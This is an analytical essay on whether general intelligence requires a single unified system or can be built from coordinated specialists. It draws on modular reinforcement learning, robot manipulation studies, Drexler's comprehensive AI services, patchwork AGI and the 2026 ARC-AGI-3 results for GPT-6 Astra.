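Suppose one level improves from 2 units off target to 1 unit off, and the others are on target. The reward is √16 − √1 = 3. Now suppose another level is fixed at 20, which is 15 units off. The reward for the same improvement is √(50,625 + 16) − √(50,625 + 1), or about 0.03. The single learner thus loses nearly all its incentive to meet the needs it still can. In the modular agent, the network responsible for the improved level still receives a reward of 3. A fairer test of shared weights would use one network with four outputs and train each output on its own reward.

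The 2023 version of the study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, extended the comparison to more environments. The modular agents again coped better with changing conditions, and their advantage held as the number of needs grew. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites this work as evidence that an agent should keep its goals separate rather than add them into one number. It also cites a proof that several rewards can express goals that no single reward can.

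Several later experiments also support using separate parts within one body. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (2026) compared two controllers with 69,900 weights each. The modular one succeeded 87.59% of the time, substantially more often than the single network, whose success rate fell to between 38% and 53% under moderate noise. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided networks adapted less well to new conditions than modular ones, even after ten times as much training. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) found a similar advantage for an agent navigating near a predator, though with only three to six training runs per design. However, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) used a single learner to balance two resources, so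 separate learners aren't strictly necessary.

These networks are tiny compared with language models, and they began with no knowledge that could transfer from one task to another. They show that a single body doesn't need a single set of weights, but they are weak evidence about what a large network would gain from sharing weights across tasks.

### Learning quickly or doing two things at once

People are bad at some combinations of tasks even when the tasks use different parts of the body. Most of us can walk while talking, but few can write one sentence while speaking another. Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues explain such limits by a trade-off in which sharing an internal representation between two tasks helps a network learn them faster but prevents it from doing them at the same time. This conflict arises when the network performs the tasks, whereas interference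 between gradients arises during training.

Consider a network with two tasks. In one, an arrow points left or right and the network has to turn a wheel that way. In the other, a voice says "left" or "right" and the network has to type the word's first letter. Both tasks need some internal signal for direction. Suppose they share one channel, which carries +1 for right and −1 for left.

If the arrow and the voice both indicate right, the channel carries +2 and both responses are correct. If the arrow indicates right and the voice indicates left, the signals cancel to 0 and the network has to guess. When the arrow and the voice are independent, they disagree half the time, so each response is correct only 75% of the time. The network can avoid this conflict by finishing the arrow task before starting the voice task, or by using a separate channel for each.

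A second channel takes longer to learn. Suppose that a network needs 100 examples to form a direction channel, and 20 more to connect each task to it:

| Design | Examples needed | Accuracy, one task at a time | Accuracy, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | 140 | 100% | 75% |
| Separate channels | 240 | 100% | 100% |

If every example and every response takes one second, the shared channel saves 100 seconds of learning, but taking turns adds one second to each pair of responses. Sharing is therefore the better choice only for an agent that expects to face fewer than 100 pairs.

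Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, used a mathematical model of an ideal, reward-maximising agent to study the choice between learning quickly and being able to multitask. Over a wide range of conditions, the agent gave up multitasking to learn faster, even though multitasking would have earned more reward in the long run. Our trouble with doing two things at once may therefore be a reasonable trade-off for learning fast rather than a defect. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deeper networks with more complex tasks. Developers can influence the outcome through training, since practising tasks one at a time favours shared representations and practising them together favours separate ones.

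AI developers can also do something that isn't possible with animals, which is to train the network with the shared channel, copy it, and give the arrow to one copy and the voice to the other. This requires only the original 140 examples, and together the two copies handle both tasks at once without mistakes. Running them takes twice the computation. It would therefore be odd to require that one running network do several things at once, because people often can't and a machine can usually get the same result by being copied.

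Running a second copy of a network doesn't help when both tasks need the same part of the body. Two copies can read two instructions in parallel, but they can't turn one wheel left and right at the same time.

### Many tasks on the same robot

Robots are the best place to test whether one network can control one body well. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) compares networks trained on many tasks with networks trained from scratch on a single task. The multitask networks learned from about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, which included more than 500 of the team's own tasks as well as public data. The comparison included 1,800 real-world trials in which the judges didn't know which network was controlling the robot.

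The broadly trained networks did best after fine-tuning on the task being tested. Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned networks beat the single-task networks in simulation and on real robots. Their advantage was clearest when conditions changed. In simulation, they were significantly better on 10 of 16 familiar tasks under altered conditions, compared with 3 of 16 under normal ones. They also learned new tasks from less data. At setting a breakfast table, a network fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task network trained on all of them.

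Without fine-tuning, one network for all the tasks performed about as well as the single-task networks in simulation and worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt this network's performance. Broad training therefore helped most as a starting point for specialists. A robot that used the best network for every job would need a different set of weights for each one, as System A does, even though all its specialists had learned from the same broad experience.

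More recent comparisons have mixed results. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested π0.5 against ACT, a smaller network. ACT succeeded more often on the basic tasks, by 29.2% to 21.2% with one arm and by 44.5% to 12.6% with two, but π0.5 handled changes in the scene better. The two networks had different training settings, and π0.5 may have needed more data. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a better result for a shared network, which was trained jointly for several kinds of robot and beat most of the specialists that other teams had tuned for a single benchmark. On a simulated WidowX arm, for example, it scored 73.7% against one specialist's 64.6%. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practising many tasks at once also improved a robot's performance on tasks it hadn't practised.

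Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, connected a robot arm at Apple to Claude Opus 5.5, a general Anthropic model that wasn't built for robots. Their harness supplied camera images and let the model write code and command movements, but it contained no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing. On twelve tasks with nine trials each, Claude succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action, a network trained for robot control, and 30 for π0.5. Claude could recover from collisions that would have ended a trial for the other two, but it still succeeded in 94 trials when collisions ended its trials as well.

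This is evidence against the strong form of the embodiment argument. The model had no body and saw no demonstrations of these tasks, yet it used a wooden spoon to reach a bottle and, when it couldn't grip a bowl, pushed it off a ledge. However, its general training may have included material about robots, and moving objects with a gripper is only part of physical skill. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for a robot.

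The same experiment shows how much a common body can cost a slow thinker. All three systems put a cube and a banana into a bowl in every one of their nine trials, but they took very different times:

| System | Average time | Times one arm could do it in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26 seconds | 138 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 30 seconds | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Apple's harness | 182 seconds | 20 |

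The general model spent 138 of its 182 seconds reasoning while the arm mostly waited. Running seven copies of the model could make up for the delay if the job were answering letters, but not when there is one arm and each movement depends on where the last one left the cube.

A system can benefit from what another system learned in a different body. Bagherieh and colleagues also gave the model a folder for notes and code while it attempted 42 simulated two-armed tasks, one after another. After one attempt at each, its success rate across all the tasks had risen from 26.4% to 57.6%, though its weights hadn't changed. In a related test, the smaller model Haiku 5.5 succeeded 19.8% of the time with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5.

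### What a common body adds

These experiments cover nearly every combination of shared weights and shared bodies:

| | One body | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **One set of weights** | Dulberg's single learner | Qwen-VLA |
| **Separate weights** | Dulberg's four learners | A different specialist on each robot |

Systems can therefore share a body with or without sharing weights. But a body can't be copied, so a system that uses one for several tasks has to set priorities among them. Suppose a household robot is carrying a full kettle when the doorbell rings, and its battery is almost empty. Systems A and B might each be excellent at pouring, answering the door and recharging, but either would still have to judge which job is most urgent, whether the others can wait, and where to put the kettle down before doing anything else. In System A, the router would have to make these judgments,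 which means comparing the specialists' jobs as well as telling them apart.

Ordinary tests don't measure this ability, because they score each task alone. If ten jobs take ten minutes each and are all due within the hour, a robot with perfect scores on all ten can finish only six, and its usefulness depends on which six it picks. Researchers have studied the parts of this problem separately. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), none of the work it reviews tests one agent that keeps rebalancing its goals, risks and use of time throughout a continuing life.

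Software without a body can face the same problem. If two copies of an assistant manage one bank account that holds $1,000, and each spends $800, they overdraw the account even though neither made a mistake on its own task. A definition that covers only cognitive work could therefore require a system to set priorities for a single calendar, account or queue, without requiring physical tasks such as making coffee.

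## Can a collection of specialists count as one general intelligence?

A router that decides whether to deal with the kettle or the doorbell first does more than forward requests. If it also remembered what each specialist had done and combined their results, we might call the whole arrangement one system. Some researchers expect general intelligence to be a well-coordinated collection of narrow systems. Others think a collection would lack something essential, however many tasks it covered.

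### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general capability could come from a large set of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, without any single agent needing to do everything. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and intended "comprehensive" to cover as much as "general" does in AGI. A fixed list of services could never be comprehensive, so the model includes the service of developing new ones.

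Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and services as tiles that each cover part of that space. A computer can describe each task and service by a long list of numbers and send each task to the service with the most similar list. Suppose a vet asks for help with X-rays of dogs' hips. If a service for human hips lies close enough, it takes the job. If the request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service that uses more resources trains a new specialist, perhaps starting from the one for human hips. If that fails, a service that uses even more resources does research on new designs.

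When Drexler wrote, software could already find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million lists of numbers within milliseconds, so the search is fast enough. But the similarity between lists also has to predict which service will do a job well, and Drexler offered that only as an idea to test.

A system that performs one bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler pointed out that a translation service could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry while using it only to translate. Unlike the specialists in System A, some of these services might therefore be generalists that are assigned only one task.

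Drexler argued that one integrated agent would need abilities equivalent to those of all these services, and equivalent ways of coordinating them, so it would not be simpler, as many people assume it would be. Calling it one agent only hides the complexity. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the parts work better when they develop together or when engineers build them separately.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, gave reasons to expect integrated agents to outcompete services eventually. Ngo was sympathetic to the prediction that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But many jobs are hard to divide among services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and repeatedly revise it. It's hard to see how one service could hold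 that impression while another wrote the essay, since the writer would need it for almost every sentence.

Ngo also argued that people reuse most of the same mental faculties from task to task, so it would be more efficient to unify services that need similar faculties. Suppose that in each of System A's specialists, 700 million of the billion weights do the same work, such as interpreting the user's request. Storing those weights once would reduce the total from 10 billion to 3.7 billion (0.7 + 10 × 0.3). But System A's makers could get the same reduction without merging the networks, by building one service that does this work for all ten specialists.

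Within one network, training determines what the signals between the parts mean. Separately built services usually exchange messages in a format that people chose, and they lose whatever doesn't fit. This is close to Ngo's main point. Ngo expected modules to be uncompetitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it connects to the others, but did not object to modules as such. If any useful part could count as a service, we could also describe the brain as a set of services, one for each lobe.

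### How could a patchwork become general?

Drexler's services could also combine without anyone planning the overall system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, the idea that general capability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and Agent A summarizes the results. Agents can do this only if they can find and understand one another, so Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards for exchanging requests and using tools, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, may matter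 as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

Trade could produce the same result with no agent in charge, because an agent that lacks a skill could buy it from another. Suppose an agent can do a job itself for $5 or hire a specialist for $1. If it costs another $6 to find the specialist, explain the job and check the result, the agent will do the work itself. If common standards cut that cost to 50 cents, hiring saves $3.50. So if dealing with other agents became cheaper, a network could become much more capable even if none of its members improved. A better program for dividing up work could quite suddenly have the same effect.

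The finance example doesn't show that several agents are necessary. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and one model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could do the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues rely more on the argument that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper agents that are good enough. This is a reason to expect a division of labour, but they report no experiment in which a network of limited agents became general.

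One proposal is that we could recognise a group of specialists as a "patchwork AGI" if it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A large research institute meets the first part of that condition, since no single employee could do all of its work. We don't usually call an institute one intelligence, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that groups can be agents with views of their own.

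A committee of three shows how. It will approve a drug only if the drug is both safe and effective:

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the committee votes on the two questions and follows its rule, it approves the drug, even though two of its three members would reject it. This is the committee's decision, and it can't be reduced to what most of its members think. A network of agents with fixed procedures could have views in the same sense. An open market has no such procedure for forming views, and Tomašev and colleagues describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs", not an entity. A definition that requires "a system" fits the committee better than the market.

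### Does intelligence have to do "more with less"?

A network could have both breadth and a procedure for making decisions and still lack intelligence, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes from capability. A pocket calculator is capable, and contains several ingenious methods for doing arithmetic, but it can't notice a similarity between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. The paper denies that a gifted mathematician is "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians are often rather poor at calculating, and we call them intelligent because they can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas, which the paper calls doing "more with less", as opposed to "more with more".

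Their example is the inverse square law. At three times the distance, gravity, the force between two electric charges, and the intensity of sound in the open all fall to a ninth. Someone who understands the law in one case can apply it to the next with only a small change, whereas a set of separate calculators would need a new calculator for each case.

They also emphasise that people can pass on such ideas in a few words. In research they cite, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Both could develop a similar pattern of brain activity by trial and error, but people could also develop it within minutes when someone explained the task.

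*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. It relies heavily on 1980 experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants first read about a general who couldn't send a whole army down any one road because the roads were mined, and so split it into small groups that converged on a fortress. They were then asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. A later study by Laura Novick and Holyoak taught students a method for working out how many plants to buy for a garden, then gave them similar problems about marching bands and cookies.

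| Problem | Help given | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, with the story presented as part of a memory test | None | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Tumour, in another experiment | None | 35–43% |
| Tumour, in two further experiments | Instruction to use the story | 100% in one; 76% in the other, counting partial solutions |
| Bands and cookies | Which numbers in the two problems matched | 50–68% |

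Of the three people who succeeded in the first row, perhaps only one had noticed the connection with the story unprompted.

Experts can be just as inflexible. Kilov cites research in which surgeons' years of practice didn't predict their scores on a surgical simulator, and neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts' superior memory for positions largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

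Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large stock of narrow routines, and that we should judge machines by the same standard. An "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules but no unifying principles or shared representations, would then count as a general intelligence.

### What do the transfer experiments show?

These results are a serious problem for any definition that requires people to spot deep similarities by themselves. The 3 out of 15 figure is imprecise (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%), but the other experiments support the same conclusion.

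The experiments with hints support a different conclusion. When the researchers told people to use the story, every participant in one experiment turned a military plan into a medical treatment. They had stored the story in a form they could reuse, and had only failed to notice that it was relevant. Separate modules for military history and medicine, with no shared representation, couldn't do this even with a hint, unless something else could translate between them. People may therefore do less with their ideas than Krakauer and colleagues suggest, but their knowledge is better connected than it would be in a set of isolated modules.

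The evidence about experts concerns skills that people already have, so we can learn little from it about how they acquired those skills or could acquire others. A neurologist who is poor at diagnosing heart disease can retrain as a cardiologist with the same brain, and will already know how to read a scan, question a patient and learn from a textbook. This is Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces. Kilov shows that the finished skills can be narrow, but we would have to ignore the learner to infer that a collection of them would be enough for general intelligence.

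Kilov accepts that experts sometimes achieve real transfer, and gives the inverse square law as an example, but suggests that scientists who make one unifying discovery after another may just be lucky. If ten thousand people each flip a coin twenty times, a few will get fifteen heads or more and look as if they had a special technique. (Kilov says about ten will, but it should be about 200, which makes luck an even more plausible explanation.) Luck may well explain who finds a unifying principle, but not why thousands of students can then learn it from a textbook page and apply it to cases their teacher never mentioned.

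A collection of specialists could meet this objection by including one component that learns new skills and another that transfers ideas between the specialists. It would then resemble Drexler's services more than a set of isolated systems.

### Can many agents provably beat one model?

The dispute so far has been about what should be called intelligence. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Position* that systems of agents will also perform better than any single model.

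They first describe the "average trap". Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (w − 2)² on chess and (w − 6)² on translation. Two specialist networks, with weights of 2 and 6, each have zero loss on their own task. A single network that gives both tasks equal importance does best at w = 4, where its loss is 4 on each. This loss grows as the best weights for the two tasks move further apart.

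However, the two specialists have two weights between them, and the generalist has only one. A generalist with two weights could reserve one for each task and also have no loss, as long as it could identify the task. The proof by Liao and colleagues gives each specialist as many parameters as the generalist, so with ten tasks the specialists have ten times as many in total. It shows that separate budgets beat a shared one, but not that specialists make better use of the same budget.

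Their other argument is that agents need far less data. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *K* the number of tasks. *D* is the number of independent quantities that matter across all the tasks together, and *d* is the number that matter in the hardest single task. If we leave out constants and assume that the router makes no mistakes, then:

- error of a single model ≈ N^(−1/D)
- error of a system of agents ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

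Suppose there are ten tasks with two quantities each and none in common, so *D* is 20. To bring the error down to 0.1, the single model needs 10²⁰ examples, while the agents need (10 ÷ 0.1)² = 10,000.

Liao and colleagues get the single model's enormous number of examples by assuming that it must learn what to do for every combination of the 20 quantities. But each request here involves only the two quantities of its own task. A single program could store the agents' 10,000 examples and answer each request by copying the most similar one. It would rarely pick an example from the wrong task, so it would do about as well as the agents. The agents have an advantage because Liao and colleagues give them, but not the single model, information about how the work divides into tasks.

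The advantage also shrinks when tasks have something in common. According to their formula, the agents need this much data relative to the single model:

K^d × (target error)^((1 − overlap) × (D − d))

With the same numbers as before, the results are:

| Overlap between tasks | Data the agents need, relative to the single model |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 1.6 |

Liao and colleagues state that the agents keep an advantage at any overlap below 100%. This is true once the allowed error is small enough, but at an error of 0.1 and an overlap of 90%, the agents need more data than the single model according to the paper's formula. Liao and colleagues also assume that data is abundant, and in the example of the two towns, separate estimates were already better under that condition.

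Real routers do make mistakes. If the router is a neural network, the analysis by Liao and colleagues implies that it needs about 100 times as many training examples to choose among 10,000 agents as reliably as among 100. Errors also accumulate when agents work in a chain. If ten agents each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent systems often fail. They blame poor arrangements of agents and recommend adding agents that check the others' work before important decisions.

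The argument gives a good reason to use several agents when somebody already knows how to divide the work. It doesn't show that several agents would outperform a single system with the same number of weights and the same information about the tasks.

### Who divides the work?

Belova and colleagues want to replace giant models with "societies" of small ones, each trained on a single field. A separate small "general-purpose" model receives each question and divides the work among these specialists. If a company asks whether to develop a new drug, this model might send one part of the question to a specialist in law and another to a specialist in biochemistry. The specialists then compare their findings and produce a joint answer.

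Each specialist would learn from an explicit map of its field, such as a *knowledge graph*, which records facts as links between items (for example, this drug blocks that enzyme). Belova and colleagues expect such maps to improve the specialists' reasoning and to serve as a common language between them. This would partly answer Ngo's worry about information lost between services, at least for knowledge that fits into a graph.

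They claim that such a society could get ever closer to the breadth of AGI and would make a single all-purpose model redundant. But the society includes a general-purpose model that divides up questions. To divide an unfamiliar question well, it needs enough legal knowledge to detect a possible legal problem and enough biochemistry to recognise a chemical one. Ngo raised the same difficulty in 2019, arguing that combining modules for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. The general-purpose model can be much less skilled than the specialists in their own fields, but it must be nearly as broad as the whole society.

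### Routers, tools and copies

Many products fall between a single model and a collection of specialists. OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a unified system. The system contained a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI said it planned to merge these abilities into a single model later.

GPT-5 therefore didn't meet the requirement that one set of weights do everything, but it wasn't much like System A either. Both of its main models could handle questions on almost any subject, and the router mainly chose between them according to how much effort a question needed. Either model could also read the earlier conversation. Customers saw a single chat window and couldn't tell how many models were behind it. A seamless interface is poor evidence that a system is unified, since Drexler's comprehensive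 services would have one too.

A model that calls tools raises a different problem. Suppose a language model sends a chess position to a chess program and repeats the move it gets back. The chess skill belongs to the program, and the model only relays the move. If the model instead has the program compare three plans, identifies the shared reason two of them fail, and explains it to a beginner, it is using the program much as a mathematician uses a calculator. Krakauer and colleagues' objection to an assemblage of calculators doesn't apply to a mathematician who uses one. We can distinguish the two cases by asking the model for something the tool can't supply, such as an explanation or a variation on the problem.

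Many copies of one model form a collection with no specialists. They share weights but not necessarily memories, and if no copy can read X-rays, having a thousand of them doesn't immediately help. The immediate benefit of adding copies is speed, for work they can do in parallel. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from the diversity of their members. They consider it an open question how far a team of identical models can gain the benefits of diversity.

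Diversity matters because a majority vote can correct one adviser's mistake only when the others don't share it. If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the advisers are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Developers can make the copies' mistakes less alike by giving them different instructions or information, but weaknesses in the shared weights may remain.

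Copies can also pool what they learn. Drexler used the example of self-driving cars, whose makers collect experience from a whole fleet and use it to train the next version for every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and the cost of training is split a thousand ways. In the long run the whole fleet benefits from what each car records, although one car may have no access to what another recorded that morning.

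### Four tests of unity

Counting models or sets of weights doesn't settle these cases. The arguments above suggest four tests that look at how the parts of a system work together:

- **Memory across tasks.** We tell the system something during one job and check whether it uses the information in another. Ngo's essay needed this, because the same impression had to guide both the thinking and the writing.
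- **Explaining its own work.** We ask the system why it did what it did in several different tasks, and whether those reasons are consistent. The forecasting site Metaculus includes a condition of this kind in one of its questions, and Wang and Ji's student, who can't explain a change of mind about the shape of the Earth, would fail it. A fluent explanation may still be false, so we also have to compare it with what the system did.
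- **Using one skill inside another.** We set jobs that need two skills at once, preferably in combinations that the makers didn't prepare for. To be fair to machines, we should allow a hint, since most people in the tumour experiments needed one.
- **Cheap new tasks.** We measure the data, computation and human work that an eleventh task requires, and compare them with the cost of learning it from nothing. If the two are equal, the system has reused none of what it already had.

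A system can pass each of these tests to varying degrees. An app store is a useful check on the tests because it offers enormous breadth but fails all four. An open market of agents would be good at adding tasks but bad at explaining its work, because many agents contribute to each result and it is hard to trace which agent was responsible for what.

Here is how the tests apply to System A, an improved System A, and System B. The improved version has a common memory, a planner that can split up unfamiliar jobs, and a service that builds new specialists from old ones.

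| Test | System A | Improved System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across tasks | Fails | Passes | Fails if it treats every request separately |
| Explaining its own work | Fails | Passes if the specialists record how they reached their results | Unknown, since its makers trained it to do ten tasks and not to explain them |
| Using one skill inside another | Fails | Passes for jobs that the planner can divide | Possible but not guaranteed |
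| Cheap new tasks | Fails, because each task needs another billion weights and its own training | Passes when an existing specialist is a good starting point | Passes when the new task resembles the old ones and training doesn't damage them |

Having one set of weights isn't enough for System B to pass any of the four tests, and the improved System A can pass all of them with many sets. The improved System A therefore has a good claim to be "a system" in the sense that Hassabis's definition requires. Ngo's objection still applies to jobs that nobody can divide, where a single network may have an advantage that no planner can match.

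The improved System A succeeds on these tests because of the parts that aren't specialists. We could check this by replacing the chess specialist with a weaker one, which would lower the chess score but leave the other nine skills and the connections between them intact. Replacing the planner with the original router would leave all ten scores unchanged, but the system could no longer explain a chess position in French.

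## Do the systems of 2026 meet the requirement?

Real products raise the same questions as the imaginary improved System A. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs as well as answer questions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

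Both men stood to gain from the claim. Brockman's company sells the model. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang's company, Nvidia, sold the chips that trained it and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported that Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, months before Astra's release. They could still be right, but we can't check the claim without knowing what it means.

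A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which found that neither man's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to The Next Web, however, Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase still leaves much unspecified. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with which tools and memory.

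The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with tests that others had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

### Scores on different kinds of work

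The results for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cover an unusually wide range of work. This selection shows the best rival score in the same announcement, where there is one:

| Kind of task | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Engineering drawings | BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% |
| Finding facts on the web | BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.8% |
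| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Medical questions from professionals | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Complex professional tasks | Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Programming in a terminal | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Hard academic questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Office workflows | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |

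Astra also scores 0.84 out of 1 at reading printed string-quartet music, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.19. No chess engine or translation program has a comparable range of abilities.

It is harder to turn the profile into a verdict. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), argues that Astra approaches or exceeds people when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but often fails when the work is long and the goal vague. That may well be true, but the percentages can't confirm it, because OpenAI's announcement gives no human scores for AutomationBench or Agents' Last Exam. Astra would be far behind skilled clerks if they score 95% on AutomationBench, but ahead of them if they score 35%.

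OpenAI has a test called GDPval for the economically valuable work that its Charter mentions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, so the launch did not show whether Astra meets the company's own standard.

Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If breadth at this level makes Astra an AGI, the same reasoning applies to at least one competitor's model.

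### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

The most widely repeated number was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is named after François Chollet's earlier tests. Players get no instructions and have to discover by experiment what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has. Players score higher by using fewer actions. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

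ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The *standard* harness treats every company's model alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
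|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

OpenAI had explained the effect in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

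A rough calculation shows how much more a model has to write when it forgets its reasoning. If working out a game's rules takes 2,000 words and choosing each move takes another 50, a model that keeps its reasoning writes about 7,000 words over 100 moves, while one that has to rediscover the rules before every move writes 205,000. Astra's actual reduction was smaller because its notes preserved much of what it had learned, in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented for each game. On games that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

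The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

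Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness may be better than the average person's score. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The public and private games may differ in difficulty, though, so we can't be sure that Astra beat the average tester.

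### Which score belongs to "the system"?

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. 吴 similarly considers the 62.7% score closer to the ability of the model alone and the 99.9% score closer to that of a complete system. OpenAI says it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that removes that reasoning doesn't match how anyone uses them.

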